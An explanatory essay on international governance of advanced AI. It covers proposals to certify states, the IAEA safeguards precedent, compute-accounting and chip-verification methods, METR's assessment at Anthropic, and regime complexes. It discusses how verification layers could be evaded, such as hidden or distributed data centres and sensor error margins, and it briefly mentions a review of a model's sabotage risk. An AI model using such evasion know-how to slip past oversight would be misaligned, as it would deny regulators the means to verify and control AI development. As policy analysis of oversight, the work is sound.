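The review selected for proposals to create new institutions, so its total of forty-nine is weak evidence of a consensus that AI needed them. It mostly set aside alternatives such as using national laws with effects abroad, applying existing international law, or giving existing organisations more to do. Maas and Villalobos caution in *International AI Institutions* that states have increasingly extended their existing norms and institutions instead of creating new ones. The number of proposals is a better measure of scholars' interest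 than of what governments were likely to build.

### Certifying states instead of companies

In August, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out the year's most detailed design, an International AI Organization that would certify whole states. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the organization would check whether a state regulates its AI developers adequately, and members would restrict trade with states that fail. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had proposed a body with almost the same name, but theirs was a discussion forum.

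The proposal covers only civilian AI, meaning all systems except those built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues thought the serious risks would appear first among companies, which were doing most of the advanced work. In 2022 American firms invested about 47 billion dollars in AI, while the US government invested about 3 billion. Trager and colleagues also expected arms control to be slow and didn't want civilian rules to wait for it. But a government that disliked the rules could avoid them by placing a project under its defence ministry.

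**The standard.** The organisation would draw up minimum standards together with national regulators and companies. States could go further, and could choose their own legal methods. As one possible version, Trager and colleagues describe three kinds of licence that every certified state would have to require:

- **For each frontier model**, defined for example as one whose training takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. The developer would tell the regulator in advance about the data, training method and hardware. The developer or an outside party would assess the risks, and the regulator would be able to check that training had really taken place on the declared hardware.
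- **For each company** that trains large models, depending on its security and its record of following the rules.
- **For each large data centre**, for example one with more than 1,000 specialised chips. The operator would account for every chip, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models.

The licences reinforce each other, since a developer without one would have trouble renting the computers it needed. The numerical limits would soon become outdated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, through better algorithms and cheaper chips. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed limit would gradually miss models as capable as those it once covered. Trager and colleagues accept that someone would have to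 keep adjusting the limit.

The organisation would audit whether a state had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. FATF's evaluations already do both, comparing a country's laws with FATF's recommendations and then judging the results against eleven outcomes. A state too small or poor to build a technical regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to punish violations itself.

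Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified state. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to that state. In the basic version, each member decides whether to adopt these restrictions, while the stronger version makes adopting them a condition of certification. Members of an agreement usually prefer to leave the effort of punishing violators to others. The stronger version makes it harder to stop enforcing than to continue, because a member that wanted to stop would have to change its laws and risk losing its own certificate.

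That version is also harder to launch. Trager and colleagues concede that if a major market left, others might follow until the arrangement shrank to its weaker form or collapsed.

### The pattern from aviation, shipping and banking

ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but leaves it to national authorities to ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Chinese law recognises foreign aircraft certificates and crew licences only if they were issued under requirements that meet the same standards. A country therefore has to meet ICAO standards if its airlines are to reach the largest markets.

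The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way. Other states' ports can detain or turn away the ships of a state that falls out of compliance. FATF puts states with weak controls on its "grey" or "black" list.

These bodies also help states pass their audits. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials, and France, Britain and Singapore offered courses. ICAO later declared Kyrgyzstan's serious safety concern resolved.

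As evidence that certification works, Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved enormously over those years, so ICAO can't account for all of the decline. They also report that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. That is good evidence that listing and auditing can get states to adopt rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to establish whether the rules reduce money laundering.

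Proponents of the aviation analogy acknowledge a larger problem with it. The great powers all want planes to land safely, but their interests in AI diverge, and certification has mostly worked where the strongest states already agreed on the goal.

### One state's path to a certificate

Suppose a country, Tarvia, has one company that trains large models and another that puts those models into medical scanners for export. Tarvia has an AI law but no licences. The International AI Organization sends auditors, who refuse certification because the law lacks several required rules and the regulator has no one who can check a training run.

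Member states then stop buying the scanners. They also refuse products from Tarvia's neighbours that contain the Tarvian model, so the neighbours' manufacturers switch to another supplier. Chip exporters in member states cancel their deliveries. The Tarvian government could hold out, but its companies would have a smaller market and ageing hardware.

Instead, parliament introduces the three licences and sets penalties. The government cannot hire enough engineers quickly, so it asks the organisation to monitor the developer on its behalf. The auditors return, conclude that a violation would lead to a real penalty, and certify Tarvia. Under the stronger version, Tarvia must also ban AI products from uncertified states. If the developer later trains a model without a licence, a Tarvian court fines it. Tarvia may lose its certificate if it ignores the violation.

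The process is convincing for a country like Tarvia, which needs foreign markets more than they need it. It would be much less convincing for the United States or China, because members would have to give up the punished country's AI and everything made with it. Border controls would be difficult even against Tarvia. Officials can identify a foreign airliner on the runway, but they can't see which AI model a scanner contains, let alone which one helped design it. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to need further development.

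World trade law may be less of an obstacle. WTO rules allow members to restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, and they favour technical requirements based on international standards, which the proposed organisation would supply. A WTO panel could still ask whether a milder measure was reasonably available. According to the paper, the controls would probably survive this test if they reduce the risks effectively.

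### A central certificate, national inspectors

Under jurisdictional certification, a central body writes the standards and judges whether states meet them. Governments remain responsible for licensing, punishment and trade restrictions, and they inspect companies themselves unless they ask for help. This places the proposal somewhere in the middle of the scale that Cihon and colleagues described, which runs from the centralised governance of trade to the fragmented governance of environmental protection.

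The main reason for dividing the work is secrecy. International inspectors would need deep access to the leading companies' systems, and Trager and colleagues think it likely that techniques would leak through the inspectors to other countries. Leaving inspections to a national regulator would help prevent this. The division works less well for setting standards, because choosing a good limit on computing power requires some knowledge of how efficient the best algorithms have become. If a company found a way to make training ten times more efficient, its government might not want an international body to know.

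The paper proposes a partial remedy based on the IAEA, which began to consider intelligence from national agencies after the Gulf War and let only a few staff see it. A state might also recommend a standard without explaining why it was needed, though others would then have less reason to adopt it.

A drawback of this arrangement is that the organisation would get its information about most companies only through their own governments. It could detect a weak law or an understaffed regulator fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble detecting a capable regulator that quietly made an exception for the national champion. The United States and China would each suspect the other of doing this. An optional registry of AI chips and their owners would give the organisation some information of its own. Leading states could also assess foreign regulators themselves, as the US aviation authority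 does.

The paper also leaves open who would control the organisation, which could be a UN body, a private non-profit or a public-private partnership. The paper suggests reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while still giving other states a voice.

### What could start in 2023

Trager and colleagues had the most ambitious timetable. They wanted a global summit to begin a process that would settle the organisation's structure within six months. Standards would follow once states agreed on the risks and the minimum rules. As a precedent, they note that in 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. Those governments were mostly wartime allies and neutrals, however, and an AI organisation would have to include rivals.

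Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal, that the regime start with a few major players and let its trade rules draw in others. Ho and colleagues also thought small groups of states might have to deal with urgent risks first, but warned that such groups can make it harder to enlist other countries later.

Separating the structure from the standards partly answers the objection that an institution would be premature, because states can agree on how to write and revise rules before they know what the rules should be. But a certificate means little without a standard, and experts had only begun to develop one. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had recently tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for dangerous abilities. Yonadav Shavit had published a method for verifying compliance with rules on large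 training runs by monitoring the computing hardware, but it was still only a proposal. States' consent had arguably become harder to obtain, since the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting sales of chips or chip-making equipment to China.

The other proposals called for less to be set up immediately. OpenAI asked companies to start with voluntary measures and left its proposed agency for later. Ho and colleagues called expert consensus a promising first step and treated controls on chips and other inputs as a longer-term measure, for when many more people might be able to build dangerous systems.

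Some of these authors have since turned to other designs or narrower requests. In work cited by *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Maas has written about a framework convention on AI, a treaty that sets general commitments and leaves the details to later agreements. Bengio's UN panel closely resembles the Commission on Frontier AI. Altman's 2026 request to the Security Council would need far less power than the inspectorate he described in 2023.

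## Whether AI could be inspected as nuclear material is

OpenAI's founders and Guterres both cited the IAEA as a model in 2023, but governments took forty years to build it, adding its main powers one at a time. Its methods work because every nuclear weapon requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh both. AI has no such material, though the chips that run it may be a usable substitute.

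### The agency came before its powers

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. That December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

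The next attempt was much more modest. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an agency to which governments would give some of their nuclear material for use in medicine, farming and power stations. Governments agreed on a statute in 1956, and the IAEA began in July 1957. Its job was to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that its help was not used for military purposes, but it had no right to inspect a country without that country's consent. In the 1960s it mostly inspected particular reactors and shipments, often because the supplier required it.

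In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The treaty came into force in 1970, and within about a year the agency's members had worked out a standard agreement for these safeguards.

Iraq then exposed a serious gap in inspections. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, a complex the IAEA had been visiting all along. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its Board approved in 1997. States can refuse the protocol, but those that accept it must declare far more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit more locations at short notice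 and take swabs to detect traces of undeclared work.

The agency existed for eleven years before the treaty that obliged most states to admit its inspectors, and for forty before it had general tools for finding hidden sites. This gives some support to founding an AI body early. Baruch had asked for all the powers at once, and his plan was never adopted. The negotiators of 1968 could build on an agency that already had inspection staff, written procedures, some practice and both superpowers as members.

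But the agency gained its powers only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers, the two had found a common interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else, and Iraq had embarrassed the inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the missile crisis as evidence that a severe threat can bring rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. Before the agency had all its powers, France and China tested weapons, and in 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI agency that took as long to gain its powers would miss many generations of models. The political setting has also changed. *International AI Institutions* notes that US policy has been moving from treaties like the NPT towards non-binding agreements.

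A further problem with the IAEA as a precedent is that the NPT does not require inspections in the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers, China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, which admit inspectors under voluntary offers. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in those countries the IAEA could conclude only that material in "selected facilities" had stayed in peaceful use or been properly withdrawn. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, the sort of states that the IAEA inspects least. A closer precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases without an international agency.

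### How safeguards work

In a country with full safeguards, the process has five steps:

1. **Declaration.** The government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and how its plants are laid out.
2. **Accounting.** Plant operators record everything that arrives, leaves or changes form. From time to time, usually once a year, they measure the whole stock and compare it with the books.
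3. **Seals and cameras.** Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements in places such as fuel stores.
4. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the plant's books with the government's reports, count and weigh items, and send samples to laboratories.
5. **Report.** The IAEA draws a conclusion about each country every year. If it cannot rule out diversion, its head reports to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

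The agency itself does not punish anyone. In 1993 it found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the samples inspectors had taken, and North Korea refused to let them visit two more sites. The Board sent the case to the Security Council. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem thirteen years before the test, so better detection would not have solved it.

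Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The agency's 2022 glossary, reproduced in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, gives 8 kilograms for plutonium. The figure allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

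Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 120 kilograms. It receives 500 and ships 480, so 140 should remain. At the end of the year the operators measure 132:

*missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = 120 + 500 − 480 − 132 = 8 kg*

A whole significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kilograms, is unaccounted for. But nobody can measure plutonium perfectly while it is dissolved in acid and flowing through pipes. Suppose the errors over the year have a standard deviation of 5 kilograms, or one per cent of what the plant received, which is roughly the accuracy the IAEA expects. If inspectors want no more than a five per cent chance of a false alarm, they can raise an alarm only when more than about 8.2 kilograms appear to be missing, so they would not raise one here. A thief who took exactly 8 kilograms would trigger the alarm slightly less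 than half the time, and would have to take more than 16 before the chance of detection reached 95 per cent. At a plant ten times as large with the same percentage error, the thief would have to take about 165 kilograms, or some twenty significant quantities, to face the same chance of detection.

Accounting alone is therefore weakest where there is the most plutonium, so inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and visits. Reactors are easier to check because their fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count.

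Time matters as much as quantity. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors should detect a theft in roughly the time it would take to turn the material into weapon parts. For separated plutonium that is a matter of weeks, on the pessimistic assumption that the country has already built the necessary workshops and tested everything else. The annual balance at the imaginary plant comes too late, so inspectors must also visit during the year to look for an abrupt theft. However, the IAEA has given more weight to the annual balance in judging its own performance, according to FDD, a think tank in Washington (2017).

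### Where the comparison breaks down

Critics objected to the nuclear comparison within weeks of OpenAI's post on superintelligence. In June 2023, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis wrote a critique for Chatham House, a London international affairs institute, and Ian Stewart wrote one for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued mainly that nuclear safeguards track a physical material, and AI has nothing quite like it.

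The most damaging difference is that software is easy to copy. A plant that loses 8 kilograms of plutonium to theft has 8 kilograms less, but a developer whose model weights are copied still has them, so an inventory would show no loss. A published model may be on thousands of computers by the next day. Inspectors could hardly control models after that, although they might still be able to control the training of new ones.

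A second difference is that AI is useful for almost everything. Kozyulin, the Russian scholar who told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely, said that verifying a comprehensive ban was technically almost impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users and the speed at which dual-use products spread into other systems. But dual use alone does not rule out inspection, since uranium fuels power stations as well as bombs, which is why the IAEA exists. AI is harder to inspect because misuse may require no visible change. To make a bomb, a country has to move its uranium or enrich it further, while a company can put a model to a forbidden use on the same machines in the same building. The number of users matters little to a rule that covers only the few organisations able to train the largest models.

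Companies' leading role in AI also makes inspection awkward. The IAEA deals with governments, which own or closely license most nuclear plants. Frontier AI belongs to competing firms, and inspectors would want to see their most valuable secrets. Jurisdictional certification, the proposal to audit states and leave companies to national regulators, was partly a response to this problem. However, states already inspect companies in other industries, such as banks and drug manufacturers.

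The last objection is that no one has agreed on an AI equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. That threshold is itself a convention, and some weapons experts have argued that a skilled designer needs much less, so an AI threshold would not have to be exact. But it would have to remain meaningful for years, and better AI methods could make it obsolete, whereas the physics of plutonium does not change.

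### Counting chips instead

Supporters of inspection reply that although models are easy to copy, the means of making them are not. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Few companies can design or manufacture these chips, and the most advanced ones depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The data centres that house the chips need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide. An inspectorate could try to account for the computing power and then check what it had been used for.

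Baker and colleagues reached this approach by starting from a framework the IAEA uses. They also considered accounting for other inputs, such as electricity or algorithms, but these have many uses outside AI. Their methods cover only projects that use thousands of high-end chips over several months, which spares universities and owners of gaming computers much intrusion. This limit also means that a model trained at large scale could later do harm at a small scale that inspectors do not watch.

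Chips are still harder to inspect than plutonium. They are less scarce, because the industry sells more of them each year, and companies have already bought huge numbers without reporting them to any international body. An inspectorate would therefore have to start without knowing how many chips were already in use or storage. It is also hard to tell from the outside what a chip is being used for. A rack of chips designing a pathogen looks much like a rack translating novels, whereas centrifuges that enrich uranium to 90 per cent leave traces that inspectors can find on a swab.

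### Methods for checking what the chips did

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal was an early attempt to solve that last problem. Every so often, each chip would save a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that each fingerprint matched the record. They would then rerun short stretches of the training to check that each copy led to the next. The inspectorate would also track chips from the factory so that it knew which ones to sample.

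This could reveal a large training run that a developer had omitted or misdescribed. It could miss small runs and anything run on chips the inspectorate did not know about. In 2023 the protocol was only a proposal. Using it would have required trustworthy software on the chips and a way to repeat the calculations without leaking the developer's secrets.

Baker and colleagues combined many such ideas two years later, drawing on published research and eighteen interviews. They divide the inspectors' task into four questions. Did the developer produce the declared models and outputs in the way it claims? Do those models pass the required tests? Do the declared jobs account for all the computing done in known data centres? Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips? Anyone cheating would exploit the question inspectors were worst at answering, so answering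 three very well would not make up for neglecting the fourth.

A rule might require every frontier model to pass a test for whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction before its developer can release it widely. To enforce this rule, inspectors would have to know that the tested model is the one customers later use, that the developer has not changed it since, and that no untested model is running elsewhere.

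The paper describes six "layers" of methods, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. The table adds a seventh method, cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer.

| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Programs, data or models that differ from the declaration | Tampering by an untrustworthy manufacturer; activity on older, insecure chips | Some features are common, but their use for verification raises unsolved problems |
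| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared job | Disguised jobs, until researchers can reliably match traffic to programs | Inspectors could fit some versions to existing chips, but still need suitable devices and analysis |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | More computing than the declared jobs explain | Jobs small enough to fit within the margin of error | Needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and secure computers for checking the results |
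| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden projects and false declarations | A project with few, loyal participants | Could start soonest |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | People who lie well | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and communications | Unknown; a state may also be unable to show its evidence to others | In use for other purposes |
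| Cryptographic proof of a model's answers | An answer from a different model than the one promised | How the developer trained the model; answers for which nobody requests a proof | Prototype, with very high computing costs |

The sensors are the closest equivalent to nuclear accounting, and they share its weakness, which is that a small percentage error in a large total can hide a significant amount. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and averaging 40 per cent of that maximum, would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in ninety days. If the sensors could estimate that total only to within five per cent, about 1.5 × 10^24 operations could be missing without inspectors being able to tell. That is more than the 10^24 that Trager and colleagues suggested as a possible threshold for a frontier model. The gap would grow in proportion to the size of the data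 centre.

Combining methods should help. Three independent methods, each with an even chance of exposing a violation, would all miss it only one time in eight, but methods are seldom fully independent. Taps and power sensors both work only once inspectors have found the building, so finding hidden data centres would require chip records, intelligence or an informant. Methods that rely on people can expose a secret site, but they are unlikely to reveal a computing job that only two or three employees know about.

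Governments have rejected inspection before when they thought it would expose too much. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could jointly guard a small computer cluster and run the checks there. The inspectors would learn whether the model had passed, but would not take the model or its training data away. Another option is hardware that blocks forbidden jobs, which would combine verification with enforcement. It would also give whoever controlled it a great deal of power over other people's computers, so the paper recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

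In July 2025 many of these technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Baker and colleagues thought that states could use whistleblowers and interviews with relatively little preparation, but that a determined state could probably evade the technical layers until research advanced substantially. They found a plausible way to tackle every difficulty they identified, which is encouraging, but engineers find many of a system's faults only after building it.

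One piece has since been built as software. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the present overhead at 70 to 95 times, which is too high for a company to prove every answer. If inspectors chose one answer in a thousand after the company had given it, the overhead would be only about 7 to 10 per cent. The proofs would still show only which model had answered, not whether it was safe.

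At the end of 2026, verification was still some way from a successful trial at a working data centre, but by then at least some people knew what an inspector would examine.

### Trends that make counting harder

Algorithmic progress is the most serious long-term problem for inspection based on chips. If costs keep falling tenfold every two years, as in the estimates Ho and colleagues cited, a training run that costs 100 million dollars today will cost 10 million in two years and 1 million in four. By then the project may be too small for the inspectorate to notice. Lowering the threshold would keep it in view, but the inspectorate would have to inspect far more organisations.

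Inspection could still be useful. The largest projects would be the first to reach each new level of capability, so an inspectorate could find out about a dangerous ability before it became cheap to develop, giving governments perhaps a few years to prepare defences. The IAEA has the more ambitious aim of keeping most countries from ever having a bomb. An AI agency that could only give governments time to prepare might still be worth having, but its supporters should make that limit clear.

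Distributed training would make AI projects harder to detect, but inspectors could still look for the chips. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, separate groups of chips train on their own for hundreds of steps before combining their results. The groups need much less communication, so they can be far apart, and inspectors looking for large buildings or unusual electricity use might overlook them. Tracking chips from the factory would give inspectors a better chance, because a scattered project still has to acquire thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues count chips in many places as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. Applying that definition would require reliable records of ownership and resale.

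A growing share of computing power also goes into running models rather than training them. Models that reason at length before answering use more of it for each task, and companies run many copies at once. A limit on training is a poor guide to what a system can do if its abilities depend partly on how long it can think. Running a model is also harder to verify than training one, because it consists of many small jobs for different customers, whose private data inspectors should not see. Inspectors who repeat a job may get a slightly different result even if the company was honest, because chips can perform the same additions in a different order, which can change the rounding. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation and to store sensitive records for later checks.

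Training and use are also becoming harder to tell apart. A company can use a finished model to write training data, run experiments or improve the code for its successor. An inspector might classify this work as ordinary use, although its purpose is to build a stronger model.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It was the deepest outside look at a frontier company published by late 2026. The assessment was voluntary, not an inspection under any agreement, but it gives some idea of what inspectors could learn and what a company would try to keep private.

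Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and that they held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. According to METR's report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic offered measurements from several stages of training, the amount of computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models for this assessment.

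METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The figure was 1.9 on a composite of many benchmarks, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Though less prominent than other findings, this one matters most for anyone who wants to govern AI by counting chips, because an inspectorate that tracked only training compute would have missed the acceleration. METR could detect it because it saw internal test results and talked to researchers.

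METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other companies move faster. The redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but readers cannot check the central estimate themselves.

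Anthropic's reason has some merit. A full account of how the company had doubled its pace would help every competitor, and publishing it for the sake of safety might speed up the race. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) offers a few outsiders deep access instead of full publication. The IAEA also keeps much of what its inspectors learn confidential. But a state under safeguards cannot delete findings from the agency's report to the Board, whereas nobody above Anthropic had a right to see METR's unredacted report.

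METR's access was still useful in one respect. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR read both versions and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a reader of the public document could not have discovered. But the review came out in November, about three months after the report it corrected, which is a long time at the pace METR was describing.

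METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check was the part of the assessment most like nuclear accounting, since it would have tracked a measurable resource to its uses. If a host cancelled an IAEA inspector's annual stocktaking, the inspector would report it as a serious matter, but METR could only mention the cancellation in its write-up.

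Dario Amodei called embedded evaluators the "key step" in making any slowdown commitment verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) quotes and rejects this claim in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR had too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR's findings, published after Gyges wrote in September, were more critical than a captured evaluator's would have been. But the point about authority still holds. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

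Reviewing a willing developer is also an easy test of whether inspection works. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4 models posed little risk of sabotage. METR said afterwards that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. An international inspectorate would have to assume that some governments would try to game its inspections.

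Giving evaluators more authority would not require publishing the secrets. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then question METR about its evidence in private, much as the IAEA's Board can question its inspectors. That would work for an American company and American legislators, but the Chinese government would still have to decide whether to believe them.

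## The regime-complex model and the United Nations' choice in 2024

By the spring of 2024, less than a year after OpenAI's founders had called for an inspectorate, some scholars had stopped looking for the right model for a single AI agency and were arguing that governments should improve the scattered institutions they already had. In September, the advisers Guterres had appointed to study the options reached much the same view. The theory behind this view came from research on crop seeds and climate change.

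### Why states end up with many institutions

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term "regime complex". A regime is the set of rules and institutions that states have agreed on for one subject. Researchers had usually studied regimes one at a time. Raustiala and Victor thought this no longer worked, because there were now so many agreements that the rules in one often interfered with the rules in another.

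Their example was the seeds and other plant material that breeders use to develop new crops. In 1983 members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted an undertaking that treated this material as a common heritage, open to everyone. The biodiversity convention of 1992 recognised each state's control over the genetic resources in its territory. Two years later the negotiators who created the WTO required its members to grant patents or a similar right over new plant varieties. In principle, the same plant could be common, national or private property under different agreements.

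Nobody had planned these contradictions. They appeared "at the joints between regimes", as Raustiala and Victor put it, because different officials and interest groups had negotiated each agreement in a different place. Negotiators often foresee the worst conflicts and write rules vague enough to allow several readings. Governments then discover what the rules mean by applying them, and later talks concentrate on the conflicts that remain. In 2001, for instance, states agreed on a treaty that put many of the main food crops into a shared pool.

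Victor and Keohane (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, gave functional, strategic and organisational reasons why regime complexes form. Climate change is several problems, and an agreement to protect forests needs different members and rules from one about power stations. Governments also want different things, and those that doubt others will keep their promises tend to prefer small deals with partners they trust. Finally, existing organisations have staff and budgets, so new tasks tend to go to them. Victor and Keohane expected the complex to last and attempts at a comprehensive climate regime to fail.

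A regime complex adapts better than a single treaty when the problem is varied, interests diverge and the facts are uncertain, because governments can change one part without renegotiating the rest. It works worse when the parts depend heavily on one another and nobody has the authority to settle conflicts between them. The Belfer Center's *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, a summary of the same research, concludes only that a complex may be preferable to "the next realistic alternative".

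The theory fits AI in general better than advanced AI. Autonomous weapons, medical devices and biased hiring software are separate problems that different officials can handle. Advanced AI involves a few companies, and one model can create risks in many fields. The strategic reason still applies to advanced AI, since the United States and China have trouble trusting each other on any subject.

### Four functions, many institutions

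Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick applied the theory to AI in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024). They thought it suited AI because governments could work on several tasks at once, choose different participants for each, and start without a treaty. They also acknowledged that, with no central coordinator, institutions may duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and a state that dislikes one body can start a rival.

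| Function | Where Klein and Patrick would put the work | Where they expect trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | A permanent body that continues the international report on AI safety led by Bengio | Careful assessments take years; companies hold much of the evidence |
| Standards | Technical standards organisations, existing UN agencies in their own fields, and the G7 for stricter rules | Democracies and authoritarian states disagree about surveillance; rival groups may write rival rules |
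| Sharing benefits | A fund like those for vaccines and medicines, with some safety conditions | Strict conditions may send poorer countries to China instead |
| Collective security | Codes of conduct, military confidence-building measures, export controls and early warning | The United States and China are competing for the same technology |

**Science.** Klein and Patrick expected quick progress here because the work is more technical than political. They liked that the IPCC does not recommend policies, but its assessments come out only every six or seven years. To produce assessments faster, they suggested dividing the subject among several panels, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did for the ozone layer. They also wanted a public registry of advanced civilian AI research, similar to what governments already run for genetically modified organisms. They thought GPAI could not do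 the job because countries had to endorse the OECD's principles to join.

Many people had proposed ICAO as the model for an AI standards agency. Klein and Patrick replied that AI is more like electricity than aviation, so each field needs its own rules. The IAEA had begun work on AI in nuclear power and the World Health Organization on AI in health. Countries could also report their AI laws to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, much as WTO members declare their subsidies.

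Dividing standards by field leaves a gap for general-purpose models. A model that can help someone design a pathogen doesn't fit within a single field such as medical devices or energy, and it may already be in wide use by the time a health agency sees it in a hospital. For advanced models, Klein and Patrick relied mainly on the G7, which could check how countries carried out its voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct. They cited FATF as a precedent, since it also began as a G7 project and the International Monetary Fund and the Security Council later accepted its standards. But China is outside the G7, and they acknowledged that it might join with Russia and others to write a different code.

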